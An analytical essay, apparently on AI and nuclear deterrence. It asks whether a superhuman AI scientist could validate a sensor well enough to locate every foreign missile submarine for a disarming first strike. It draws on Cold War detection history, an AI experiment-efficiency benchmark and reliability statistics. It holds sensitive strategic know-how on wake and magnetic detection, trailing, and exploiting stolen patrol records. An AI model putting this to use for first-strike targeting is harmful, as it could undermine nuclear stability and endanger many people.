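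Being close to the surface would have helped, but moving slowly would not have helped a radar detect ship waves. At 4 knots, the longest waves a hull makes are less than 3 metres long, and they weaken by a factor of about 100,000 over 5 metres of depth. The failure is good evidence against finding slow boats by their waves, even with a strong hint about where to look. It is much weaker evidence about fast boats, or about effects that don't depend on those waves. The Navy would have learned more from a series of runs at different speeds than from one supposedly ideal case.

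Secrecy makes such results hard to use. According to Beck and colleagues, outside experts thought the Navy might have reported some successes as failures to mislead the Soviets. Beck and colleagues also do not say how many images NASA had or how its analysts searched them.

The first trials of SOSUS, the American network of underwater microphones, went better. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a page on an educational website about underwater sound, dates the project's funding to late 1950. Engineers started with six microphones off Eleuthera in the Bahamas, in water 12 to 305 metres deep, according to Carter. In January 1952, they added a full-size array, a line of 40 microphones about 300 metres long, on the seabed at a depth of 440 metres. In tests, the array detected an American submarine.

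The Navy ordered six stations that June. Merrill, a retired Navy engineer, connects the order to successful detections at Eleuthera and Sandy Hook. The Navy went from funding the research to ordering a working system in about 18 months.

Testing continued after the order. *SOSUS/IUSS*, a log of the system's history by Castillo, Holdzkom and Smock, lists another evaluation in May 1954 and a test of three stations together in November 1955. In 1961, the network tracked the USS *George Washington*, the first American missile submarine, across the Atlantic to Britain.

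SOSUS had two advantages that NIDAR lacked. Scientists already knew that a layer of the ocean carries low-frequency sound over great distances, and the loud, steady tones of propellers and machinery gave them a strong signal to listen for. A superhuman scientist who found an equally strong and well-understood effect might also need only a short trial to show that it was real.

Even so, the operators picked up sounds they did not expect. They attributed one to a "Jezebel Monster", named after the code name Project Jezebel. It turned out to be the calls of blue and fin whales, according to DOSITS. A trial can show that a sensor detects a submarine, but it may end before the operators have encountered everything else that produces a similar signal.

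### The SSBN Security Program

The tracking of the *George Washington* was a success, but also a warning that another country might learn to do the same. For most of the 1960s, however, this was not the Navy's main concern. Rozmus recalls in *SSBN Security* that until 1968 the orders for missile submarines in the Atlantic ranked staying undetected third, after receiving communications and keeping the missiles ready. Rozmus, a founding member of the programme that later studied the problem, explains that the war plan called for launching everything at once, so surviving for a long time seemed less important.

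This changed when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made second-strike capability the basis of American nuclear planning. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, then examined whether the submarines could survive. In most areas, it found "insufficient data and understanding" to estimate the threat reliably. It added that in many cases the physics was too poorly understood for anyone to sensibly develop countermeasures.

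In 1968, John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, proposed a separate budget for research on the submarines' survival. He acknowledged in his memorandum that the technologies resembled those for hunting submarines. But he feared that people who worked on both problems would come to neglect one of them, and he hoped that competition between two groups would improve both.

The SSBN Security Program took shape between 1969 and 1971, with the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University in charge of the technical work. Holmboe and Seymour, two of the program's managers, wrote in *APL's Submarine Security Program* (1992) that the team was told to leave "no stone unturned", worry little about cost, and base its work on what the laws of physics permit instead of what intelligence agencies had observed. A list of known Soviet sensors would have left out anything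 the Soviets had hidden or had not yet invented.

The laboratory developed a procedure for investigating each physical effect:

1. Decide whether the effect deserves attention, considering the size of the signature, the way submarines operate, the state of the technology and whether the threat would affect one boat or the whole force.
2. Identify the technical uncertainties. For sonar, one was how much a receiver could amplify a signal above the noise when the ocean itself kept changing.
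3. Set research goals for the uncertainties that matter, then work on them in theory, in the laboratory and at sea. The research has to cover the background as well as the submarine.
4. Assess the threat, usually with models, simulations and full-scale tests at sea. If the result is negative, document it and stop.
5. If the threat still seems feasible, change the submarines' tactics or equipment and gather more information.
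6. Keep reviewing the priorities, and return to old ideas when circumstances change.

A quotation from Rear Admiral Robert Wertheim, who ran the Navy office in charge of the programme in the 1970s, hung in a hallway at the laboratory: "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat." NIDAR illustrates his point, because without a proper test neither its supporters nor its critics could settle whether radar could detect submarines.

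The laboratory could not answer many of the programme's questions from calculation and existing data, so it went to sea. It installed vans on large supply ships so that scientists could live and work aboard during long measurements of the water's temperature, conductivity and movement. In 1974, researchers used a P-3 patrol aircraft to study magnetic fields. They were also the first to tow a superconducting *gradiometer*, which measures how a magnetic field changes from one point to another. In 1976, they fitted probes to a submarine to take measurements in the Sargasso Sea. Other instruments measured light, fluorescence and weak radiation. Laboratory staff often sailed on the submarines.

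In the early 1980s, the laboratory also began a worldwide database of the ocean conditions that affect detection. A navy with such a database could choose better test sites and would already have some of the data needed to study each new signature.

The programme did find weaknesses. Rozmus lists certain steady tones in the submarines' noise, brief sounds, some contaminants in the wake, and the routines for raising periscopes and masts. The Navy developed equipment or tactics to reduce each risk. Only the contaminants suggest a detection method that might have been unfamiliar to outsiders, and Rozmus does not identify them or give a detection range.

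In the mid-1980s, new assessments showed that the submarines' operating plans assumed a single surprise attack, which left the submarines poorly prepared for a long war. The programme helped to rewrite those plans. Rozmus also thinks the programme missed an important danger, because nobody properly considered what would happen if a spy obtained the submarines' secret operational data. Following the laws of physics was a good way to search for new sensors, but it would not have revealed John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had worked in the operations centre for the Atlantic submarines and sold secrets to the Soviet Union for years.

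Holmboe and Seymour write that an investigation usually needs testing at sea to produce an authoritative result. Their laboratory ran the tests, so they had an interest in this conclusion. But the Defense Science Board had complained about missing data before the programme existed, and the laboratory's procedure allowed it to drop weak ideas before testing them at sea. Sea tests are also not always necessary, since theory was enough to rule out detecting a slow, deep submarine by its ship waves.

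The laboratory still works this way. Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program*, a page about attack and guided-missile submarines, describes detailed physical models that researchers validate with full-scale tests at sea. In September 2026, APL announced a new test vessel, *Sea++*, intended to speed up experiments on the water.

The missile-submarine programme continues too. HigherGov's *SSBN Security Technology Program* lists spending of $30.7 million in 2014 and a request of $63.3 million for 2026. A call for proposals reported by CBRNE Central covers acoustic, chemical, optical, electromagnetic, hydrodynamic and radiological signals, with effects expected up to 20 years ahead. Shephard's *Raytheon obtains SSBN research contract* describes a three-year, $9.51 million contract to research new non-acoustic effects. Raytheon must model and validate both the clutter and the submarine's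 signature, the same pairing the laboratory's procedure required decades earlier.

Outsiders cannot check how well all this has worked, because the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) classifies the programme's details as secret. The programme has already searched systematically for effects that the laws of physics allow, so anything a superhuman AI scientist found would be something the programme had missed, or had found and kept secret.

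### How much a better experimenter could save

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best recent measurement of how well AI chooses experiments, gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI agent wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

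The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the computing time. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

At sea, a similar skill would reduce the number of runs needed, though any competent team could achieve some of that reduction. To compare two depths, two speeds, two sea states and two times of day, a team can cover every combination in 16 runs and use all 16 results in each comparison. Changing one condition at a time would take 40 runs to reach the same precision.

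A team can also stop a trial early. A trial of fixed length needs about 25 runs to distinguish a detector that is right 80% of the time from one that guesses, with a 5% risk of error either way. If a separate group checks the result after every run and stops the trial once the evidence is strong enough, it takes roughly 14 runs on average. The operators stay blind because only that group sees the answers.

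A superhuman scientist could save more by predicting results and skipping runs that would teach it little. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. Sea trials would probably be harder to predict, because the weather varies much more than a laboratory's repeated experiments do.

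The TasteVal problems were also unusually convenient. Scoring typically took less than ten minutes and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could have been due to chance. A trial with one's own submarine does give a clear answer, since one can check in the log whether the boat was there, but each answer may take half a day of a submarine's time.

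Current models also often fail to check whether a result is repeatable, which would be a serious weakness at sea. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. An experimenter with that habit could easily have believed in NIDAR after one afternoon of good results. A superhuman scientist could learn to avoid this mistake from any statistics textbook.

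Suppose a human team would need 60 runs in each season, at two a day, starting on the first of January, April, July and October. The table applies first the TasteVal figure and then a much larger saving to this imaginary programme. Nobody has shown that either holds for work at sea.

| Runs in each season | Total days at sea | Days from the first run to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 303 |
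| 26 (2.3 times the efficiency) | 52 | 286 |
| 6 (10 times the efficiency) | 12 | 276 |

A tenfold gain would free a submarine and its escorts for 108 days, which would matter a great deal to a navy with few to spare. But it would shorten the programme by only 27 days, because the team would still have to wait for October.

Testing in rough weather requires a similar wait. If the detector must be shown to work in five separate storms and a suitable storm arrives every ten days on average, the trial will take about 50 days. The AI can reduce the number of runs in each storm without losing much information. With the earlier correlation of 0.3, six runs are worth about 2.4 independent ones, compared with 3 for 20 runs. But the AI cannot replace the other four storms with more runs in the first.

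More ships in the same region would not solve this problem either. In a related point about computing, Jaffe and Sherburn write that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

A navy could save time by running trials in different parts of the world at once. The North and South Atlantic have opposite seasons, so two teams could cover all four seasons in a little over three months. Ships could also use forecasts to find storms. This would be a sensible way to look for obvious failures early. But the two oceans differ in their layers of temperature and salt, their currents and their marine life, and a faint signature could depend on any of these.

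A team building a detector for winter use in the Norwegian Sea eventually has to test it there in winter. If a trial in February reveals a fault that takes the engineers until April to correct, they have to wait until the next winter to test the corrected version.

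## Checking the detector against foreign submarines

Suppose the detector has passed its winter trials and finds the navy's own missile submarines 80% of the time. Its purpose, however, is to find another country's submarines. The navy has to use the trial results to estimate how often the detector would find those, then check the estimate against whatever ground truth it can get.

### What changes from one navy's boats to another's

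The effects of some differences, such as size, are easy to calculate. The 170-metre example submarine shifts the sea surface above it by about 4 millimetres. China's Type 094 missile submarine is about 135 metres long and 12.5 metres wide, according to published estimates. At the same depth and speed, the same simplified model gives a shift of 3.8 millimetres. The navy can measure a boat's length from a satellite photograph of its port, so it can make this correction without going to sea.

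The captain's choice of depth and speed matters far more. In 1968, the Soviet rear admiral N. Gonchar wrote that submarines hunting American missile boats would have to search at depths of 130 to 240 metres, according to a catalogue of declassified papers in the CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War*. Descending from 130 to 240 metres reduces the surface shift by a factor of 4.5, and slowing from 5 to 3 metres per second reduces it by another factor of 2.8. A navy that knew the hull perfectly but only guessed at the depth and speed could be wrong about the shift by more than a factor of ten.

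Other parts of the wake depend on details of the propulsor that photographs generally don't show, because navies often cover it in port. When a submarine moves at a steady speed, its propulsor pushes water backwards about as hard as the hull drags water forwards. The two nearly cancel, leaving swirl and turbulence that depend on the shape of the blades. A pump-jet, a rotor inside a duct, leaves a different pattern from an open propeller.

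Theorists can also calculate part of the magnetic disturbance, but not all of it. The Earth's field magnetises the steel, and they can calculate this *induced* magnetism from the hull's dimensions, the amount of steel and the local field. The horizontal part of the field is about 40,000 nanotesla near Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, but only about 10,000 in the Barents Sea, where Russia operates some of its own. The same hull heading north would therefore have about four times as much induced magnetism along its length near Hainan as in the Barents Sea.

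The steel also has *permanent* magnetism, which it acquires in the shipyard and during years of dives, as water pressure squeezes the hull. Navies reduce it by wrapping the boat in cables and passing large currents through them. The owner measures the remaining magnetism by sailing the boat over magnetometers on the seabed, but a foreign navy cannot calculate it from the boat's dimensions.

Suppose the foreign navy knows only that the hull's total signal at 500 metres is between 0.2 and 2 nanotesla. A sensor that needs 1 nanotesla could then detect the boat out to somewhere between 290 and 630 metres. An aircraft carrying this sensor 150 metres above the sea could detect the 2-nanotesla boat at any depth in Gonchar's range, but would miss the 0.2-nanotesla boat below about 140 metres.

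| Difference between the boats | Effect on the wake | Effect on the magnetic disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Hull shape and displacement | Calculable for the surface shift | Calculable for induced magnetism, given the amount of steel |
| Propulsor | Needs measurement (swirl, turbulence) | Needs measurement (corrosion currents between blades and hull) |
| Coatings | Needs measurement (roughness) | Needs measurement (damaged paint changes the corrosion currents) |
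| Magnetic treatment | None | Needs measurement |
| Depth and speed | Calculable, but only if someone knows the crew's habits | The same, though speed matters less |
| Home waters | Needs measurement (layers of temperature and salt) | Mostly calculable from maps of the Earth's field |

A superhuman scientist could accurately work out every entry that can be calculated and put sensible limits on many of the others. It could also build the detector around effects that vary little between submarines. A rule learned only from the navy's own submarines might respond to the swirl from one propeller, and trials with those submarines would never reveal the mistake.

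### Where ground truth on foreign boats comes from

A navy has four main ways of learning where a foreign missile submarine was:

| Source | Accuracy | Number of cases | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of ports | Metres, until the boat dives | Up to two per patrol, on leaving and returning | Shallow water, escorts, boats about to dive |
| Trailing by attack submarines | Roughly a kilometre, for days or weeks | Few boats, but a long record of each | Noisy boats and careless crews |
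| Fixed hydrophones | Tens of kilometres | Many if the boats are loud, hardly any if they are quiet | Loud boats, usually the older or faster ones |
| Stolen patrol records | As good as the crew's own navigation for logs; only a patrol area for orders | Possibly years of patrols, possibly none | Whatever the spy could reach; possible forgeries |

Stefanick argues that navies must assume satellites can detect any submarine in port or on the surface. But a submarine moving at 5 metres per second can be 18 kilometres away an hour after it dives and more than 400 kilometres away after a day, so a satellite image is soon little help in locating it.

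Port images are more useful for counting. If they show ten of a navy's twelve missile submarines at the pier, at most two are at sea. On a day when all twelve are in port, any report of a missile submarine at sea is false, although the detector may have found an attack submarine. This is an easy way to measure false alarms. It fails if the owner can hide boats in tunnels or covered docks, because a hidden boat and one on patrol are both missing from the images.

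Fixed hydrophones can detect submarines in the open ocean, but they locate them only roughly. DOSITS's *How is sound used to find submarines?* gives an estimate that in the early 1980s the American SOSUS network could locate a Soviet missile submarine to within 93 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 27,000 square kilometres, the area of about 68 Sentinel-1 wave-mode images. If a detector raises a false alarm in 2% of such images, it will average 1.4 false alarms inside the circle even if the submarine has left, so an alarm there would be very weak evidence that the detector works.

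An AI could estimate these positions more precisely by combining several hydrophone contacts with the date the boat left port, since a submarine can travel only a limited distance in a day. It could not do this for a boat that the hydrophones never detected.

Trailing gives much better positions. The CIA's *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force* (1971) explains that one way to keep contact with missile submarines is to follow them from their bases. This takes enough speed and a sonar that can hold contact continuously. The best Soviet submarine for this, the V class, could reach about 32 knots but was too noisy to trail a submarine undetected. A quieter hunter that only listens can tell what direction its target is in and, as Stefanick explains, can find its location by manoeuvring.

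If an aircraft flies over with the new sensor and reports a submarine, it may have detected the navy's attack submarine rather than the foreign one that the attack submarine is following. The navy would need separate flights over its attack submarine alone to learn to tell the two apart.

### The boats nobody followed

A navy can follow noisy boats more easily than quiet ones, so noisy boats dominate its records. In a hypothetical foreign fleet, half the boats are noisy and half are quiet. The navy's attack submarines follow 80% of the noisy boats and 10% of the quiet ones, and the new detector finds 95% of the noisy boats and 50% of the quiet ones. If the navy tests the detector on the boats it followed, which include eight noisy ones for every quiet one, it measures a detection probability of 90%. The detection probability across the whole fleet is about 73%.

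If the new effect were unrelated to noise, the noisy boats would be a fair sample. That may be the case for permanent magnetism, but it is unlikely for a wake, because going faster makes a boat louder and its wake stronger. A captain who slows down to avoid sonar also weakens the surface shift, even if he doesn't know about it.

The navy could send an aircraft with sonar buoys to every alarm to find out how often the alarms were false. But it wouldn't learn about the submarines that the detector missed, because no aircraft would search where there had been no alarm.

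Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The fewer marked fish they find, the higher the estimate. A navy could treat sonar and the new detector as the two catches, but the estimate would be too low if the same submarines were hard for both methods to find. Suppose 20 boats go on patrol, ten easy to find and ten hard. Each method finds 90% of the easy boats and 10% of the hard ones, or ten in total. On average, about 8.2 boats appear on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12 boats instead of 20.

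If the port images show that 20 boats left, the navy knows that its estimate of 12 is wrong. But it still doesn't know where the others went or why it missed them, and the AI would learn most from those boats.

### American trailing in the Cold War

The United States collected more ground truth on foreign missile submarines than most outsiders realised. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that it developed substantial abilities to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Polmar and Moore explain in *Cold War Strategic ASW* that hunting Soviet missile submarines became a major role of the US Navy, especially its attack submarines.

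According to Time's *Russia*, a magazine report from the period, Soviet submarines were slower and noisier than American ones and could not dive as deep. These limits made them easier to find. When American ships caught one, a captain would sometimes play *The Volga Boatmen* over and over through an underwater loudspeaker until the submarine surfaced. Such an encounter gives the submarine's position accurately but shows little about how a missile submarine behaves on an undisturbed patrol.

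Secret trails were much better in this respect. In the spring of 1978, the USS *Batfish* followed a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine for 44 days. Even that long a trail would have provided little data for testing a satellite detector. If today's two Sentinel-1 satellites had been in orbit, they would have taken an average of about 0.2 wave-mode images with that submarine underneath, so the Navy would have needed about five such trails to label one image.

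An aircraft could have collected many more measurements by flying over the submarine repeatedly. But the *Batfish* would have had to keep reporting positions to guide the aircraft, and every transmission would have risked revealing that it was following the submarine. All the measurements would also have been of a single submarine.

Trailing became harder from the 1970s onward. New Soviet missiles could reach the United States from the Barents Sea or the Sea of Okhotsk, so the boats that carried them stayed in bastions near home instead of crossing the Atlantic past American hydrophones. Newer boats were also much quieter. Soviet shipyards got some help from milling machines that could cut smoother propellers, which Toshiba and a Norwegian company sold them illegally in the early 1980s.

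The Americans followed Soviet missile submarines into the bastions. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) explains that US strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted these submarines. The Navy had plenty of boats for this work. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Stefanick also finds that the range at which passive sonar can detect submarines seems to be shrinking for all navies.

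Long and Green are probably right that scholars treated submarines as safer than they were. But the best American records for validating a new detector are of the Yankees and their contemporaries, which navies have since retired. The record for today's quiet submarines would be much thinner, and if a navy could reliably follow all of them, it would have little need for the new detector.

### SOKS and the six-day trail

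The Soviet Navy is the only one publicly credited with following a foreign missile submarine by its wake. Its attack submarines carried a set of sensors called SOKS, a Russian abbreviation for "wake object detection system". David Hambling reports in *Popular Mechanics* that SOKS first appeared on the submarine K-14 in 1969 and that later versions appeared on every new generation of Soviet and Russian attack submarines. In photographs, the sensors look like a row of spikes and cups on small fins.

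According to Soviet accounts, the attack submarine K-147 followed an American missile submarine, probably the USS *Simon Bolivar*, for six days in the 1980s without using sonar. Many articles connect this story with a CIA report that the agency declassified in 2017 with whole pages blacked out. The CIA catalogue lists the report as *Soviet Antisubmarine Warfare: Current Capabilities and Priorities* and dates it to September 1972, more than a decade before the trail, so it cannot confirm the story.

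The report does show that American intelligence took the physics seriously. According to Hambling, it discusses several traces that a submarine leaves in the water. The metal blocks that protect the hull from corrosion release zinc, the cooling pipes shed nickel, and the machine that makes oxygen for the crew releases hydrogen. Together these traces may amount to a few tenths of a part per billion. The reactor also makes some substances in seawater faintly radioactive, and a large submarine discharges several thousand gallons of cooling water a minute, perhaps 10 °C warmer than the sea.

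Such a trace weakens quickly. For example, if the submarine moves at 5 metres per second and discharges 5,000 US gallons of warm cooling water a minute, and that water mixes evenly through a wake as wide as the hull, the wake is only about 0.005 °C warmer than its surroundings. A good oceanographic thermometer can measure that difference. But a hunter that rises or sinks a few metres may cross a natural layer where the temperature changes much more, so it would need several sensors and a lot of computing. According to the report, Soviet computing was far behind at the time.

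The CIA also thought that a sensor able to detect a wake optically several hours after a submarine had passed "could theoretically be built now", but it didn't know whether the Soviets had built one. It reported that they had apparently detected their own nuclear submarines by radioactive traces, but Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) says the CIA had no evidence that they used this method operationally. The CIA judged that Soviet submarine hunting as a whole fell far short of what was needed against American missile submarines.

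SOKS's success against Soviet submarines was little evidence that it would work on American ones. The amount of radioactive material in a wake depends on the reactor's shielding and the metals in the cooling system, and the amount of zinc depends on how the owner protects the hull. None of this can be calculated from the submarine's length and width. The Soviets therefore had to test SOKS near an American submarine to learn whether it could detect one.

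The evidence that they succeeded is thin. Julhelm and C-Wolf (2018), two anonymous members of a forum for submarine games, discuss the story's source. Julhelm dates the trail to 1985 and traces the story, through a book by Polmar, to an article that Rear Admiral Ye. Buzov published in a Russian naval journal in 2003. Another member says the trail lasted five days instead of six. A retired officer writing about the history of his own navy's sensors may well know what happened, but he has a reason to present it favourably.

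C-Wolf raises the better objection that a hunter first has to find the wake. If the wake lasts three hours behind a boat moving at 5 metres per second, it is 54 kilometres long. A hunter crossing 10 million square kilometres of ocean at random, at 10 metres per second, would take about 11 months on average to run into it, even if the hunter were always at the right depth. In an area of 100,000 square kilometres, it would take less than three and a half days on average. So K-147's crew must have had a good idea of where to look or been extremely lucky.

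K-147 could have waited near a port or used intelligence about American patrols. A Soviet article in the CIA's files recommends identifying in advance the parts of the ocean from which missiles could reach the most important targets, and watching them in peacetime. K-147 may also have used sonar at the start or to regain a lost trail. SOKS would then have helped it follow a submarine but not search for one, and the story would not show whether SOKS could find all of a country's submarines at once.

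The best argument for SOKS is that the Soviet and Russian navies kept paying for it. *The Washington Post* reported in 1986 that American analysts had identified 13 Soviet institutes doing important research on submarine hunting, some of it on infrared, electromagnetic and laser sensors. One intelligence official called the effort "massive". A navy would probably not keep a useless device on its best submarines for decades, but a device that helps a submarine follow another it has already found would be worth keeping even if it failed most of the time.

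SOKS probably detects wakes under some conditions, and K-147 may have followed one. Nobody outside the two navies knows how many other attempts failed, how often the sensors indicated a wake where no submarine had been, or whether SOKS worked on more than one class of American boat. Comparing K-147's log with the *Simon Bolivar*'s would settle whether K-147 trailed the American boat, but each navy has only its own boat's log.

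### What stolen patrol records could add

A spy can sometimes bring the two halves together. John Walker worked for three years in the operations centre for the Atlantic submarines. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Soviets used his information and other intelligence to restructure their naval war plans. The Americans had good sources too. An unnamed American intelligence official said the Navy learned from them that there would be "more holes in our submarines" than it had expected, so it had to rewrite its own war plan.

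Rozmus later asked what would happen if an opponent had every missile submarine's patrol order almost as soon as the Navy issued it. He worried that the opponent could find the boats while they were still at sea, and wondered whether the Navy could organise patrols so that the orders would reveal no more than an opponent could learn by watching the port.

Stolen logs would be useful to a detector's developer even years later, because they could label old recordings just as a navy's own logs could. They would include the patrols that no hydrophone or attack submarine detected, so they would largely avoid the bias toward boats that are easy to find. In Walker's time, they would have been of little use for this because hardly any recordings of the open ocean existed. Today a developer could match a log from 2016 to images that anyone can download.

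Patrol orders are less useful than logs because they give only an area. If that area measures 500 by 500 kilometres, it is as large as 625 wave-mode images, so the order is not enough to identify which image had a submarine underneath. It can still help to identify images that almost certainly had no submarine underneath, which makes the comparison recordings cleaner.

Suppose a spy obtained complete logs for a foreign fleet that kept an average of five boats at sea for ten years. About 50 wave-mode images would have been taken above one of those boats. If a rule picked correctly 75% of the time on the navy's own submarines and worked equally well on the foreign ones, it would have about a 97% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level with 50 matched pairs. A rule that was right 60% of the time would have about a one in three chance of passing.

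The AI would have to settle on the rule before it used the stolen logs, as with any held-out data. It would also have to consider that the owner might have planted them. It could compare the logs with port images and hydrophone contacts, although a careful forger would have made the departures and returns match. Even genuine logs from ten years ago may not match the boats today, because the owner may since have replaced a propulsor, demagnetised a hull again or told its captains to go deeper.

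## How much testing a disarming first strike would demand

A detector that finds foreign missile submarines 80% of the time would be a poor basis for a disarming first strike, even though it would be one of the most valuable sensors any navy has owned. If five submarines are at sea and each has an independent 80% chance of being found, the chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

How much proof a detector needs depends on what its owner wants to do with it. To show that an *effect exists*, a team only has to show that the readings depend on the submarine, which a rule that is right 60% of the time can do over enough trials. To show that a *detector is useful*, the navy has to find more submarines with it than without it. SOSUS met that standard in the 1950s without hearing every submarine, and when it missed one, the navy could listen again the next day. A leader who *stakes the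 country* on a first strike needs every submarine's position at the same moment and gets no second attempt.

### From one submarine to all of them

To have a 95% chance of finding all five submarines, the detector has to find each one with a probability of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%. How many trials would show that it can?

If a detector finds the submarine with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it has a probability of pⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. A detector that falls short of the required p could also do this by luck. The team therefore makes n large enough that such luck would occur at most 5% of the time, which means pⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

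n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Here ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(p) is −0.01026, so n is about 290. If the detector has no misses in that many trials, the team can claim the required 99% detection rate with 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

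For submarines, the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of boats:

| Submarines at sea | Required chance of finding all | Required chance of finding each | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98.98% | about 290 |
| 5 | 99% | 99.80% | about 1,490 |
| 10 | 95% | 99.49% | about 580 |
| 10 | 99% | 99.90% | about 3,000 |

A single miss in the five-submarine programme raises the number of trials required from about 290 to about 460, and a second raises it to about 615. A detector that exactly meets the required reliability has only a 5% chance of completing 290 trials without a miss. For an even chance of doing so, a detector could miss no more than about one submarine in 420.

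At two trials a day, a navy could run 290 with its own submarines in about five months, but 3,000 would take four years. The attack would target foreign submarines, though, and the ones a navy manages to follow are often the easiest to find.

The best peacetime test would be to track a whole foreign fleet. Port images show when each submarine leaves and returns, so the tracks could be checked without the submarines' logs. If the detector follows something for ten weeks and the track ends where a missile submarine surfaces, it has almost certainly followed that submarine. With five submarines always at sea on 70-day patrols, about 26 patrols end each year, so 290 perfect tracks would take 11 years.

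That count is probably too strict, because a strike needs the submarines' positions at only one moment. If every five days of a patrol counted as a separate trial, the navy would have 290 trials in less than ten months. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much the weeks of a patrol have in common.

### Three thousand false contacts

The attacker also has to distinguish real submarines from false alarms. If 30 million square kilometres of ocean are divided into cells of one square kilometre, a detector that raises a false alarm in one cell in 10,000 produces 3,000 false contacts per sweep, or 600 for each of the five submarines. The attacker could try to destroy every contact, but *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, puts China's entire arsenal at about 600 warheads.

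An overall accuracy figure would hide this problem. A detector that never reported anything would classify 99.99998% of the cells correctly, since only five contain a submarine. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a similar problem with safety monitors in driverless cars. They show that records which don't separate unnecessary interventions from missed ones can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

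A second look removes most false contacts if it comes quickly. In ten minutes, a submarine moving at 5 metres per second travels 3 kilometres, so a real one must still be in one of the roughly 28 cells around the first contact. The chance of a new false alarm in those cells is 0.28%. After six hours, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of more than 36,000 cells, which will nearly always contain a false alarm.

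| Time until the second look | Cells the submarine could have reached | False contacts that a second false alarm seems to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 28 | about 8 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | about 290 |
| 3 hours | 9,200 | about 1,800 |
| 6 hours | 36,600 | about 2,900 |

Stefanick notes that combinations of satellites can already revisit most of the ocean every few hours. That is fast enough to follow ships, but far too slow for a disarming first strike.

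Requiring two detections also makes the detector more likely to miss a boat. If it finds each boat 99% of the time in a single look, the chance of finding all five in both looks falls from 95% to 90%. It would be better to accept any contact that appears in at least two of three looks, taken ten minutes apart. This would find each boat 99.97% of the time and leave about 50 false contacts.

A second sensor that uses different physics could remove most of those false contacts. If it wrongly confirmed one in a hundred, an average of one would remain for every two searches. It would also have to recognise real submarines almost every time, because wrongly rejecting 1% of them would bring the chance of getting all five submarines back down to 95%.

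If the second sensor is on an aircraft, the aircraft has to fly to each contact. Stefanick estimates how much this slows a search by multiplying the number of false alarms per hour by the hours needed to check each one. If the result is well below 1, false alarms hardly slow the search. For an aircraft that searches 1,000 cells an hour, gets 0.1 false alarms an hour and spends half an hour on each, the result is 0.05. For a satellite system that produces 3,000 false contacts an hour, with the same half hour per check, it is 1,500, so at least 1,500 aircraft would have to be checking contacts at any time. With only 50 false contacts an hour, 25 aircraft would be enough.

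### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the errors in each look are independent. A false alarm caused by camera noise will probably be gone ten minutes later, but one caused by a group of internal waves may still be there. If a tenth of the 3,000 false contacts come from such lasting features, about 300 will remain after any number of quick looks. A second sensor that responds to the same waves won't remove them either.

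Misses can also have a lasting cause. Imagine that a detector misses 1% of submarines, half because of random noise and half because a layer of water hides their signature for days. More looks can eliminate the random misses but not the others, so the detection probability can't rise above 99.5%. The chance of finding all ten submarines is at most about 95%, however often the satellites pass.

Misses that share a cause can occasionally help the attacker. If the 1% of misses all occurred on the same few days, when the detector missed every boat, it would find all five on the other 99% of days. An attacker who could recognise the bad days would wait for a good day to strike.

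But shared causes can make trials very misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when one test result makes the next more or less likely. They found that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing starts, even good results will eventually lower it. In some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures.

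A simple example shows how this can happen. Before the trials, analysts think there is a 90% chance that the trials are realistic and the detector finds 99% of submarines. They see a 10% chance that the trials are too easy, perhaps because the detector responds to something peculiar to their own country's submarines. In that case, the detector would pass every trial but might fail in a war.

A run of 290 successes has about a 5% chance if the trials are realistic, but it is certain if they are too easy. After such a run, the analysts should raise the probability that the trials were too easy from 10% to about 69%. One or two misses would have been better evidence that the trials were realistic.

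### How far theory can replace trials

A superhuman scientist who understood a detector as well as engineers understand bridges might need far fewer trials. Engineers know why bridges stand up, so they don't send 290 trains across a new one before opening it.

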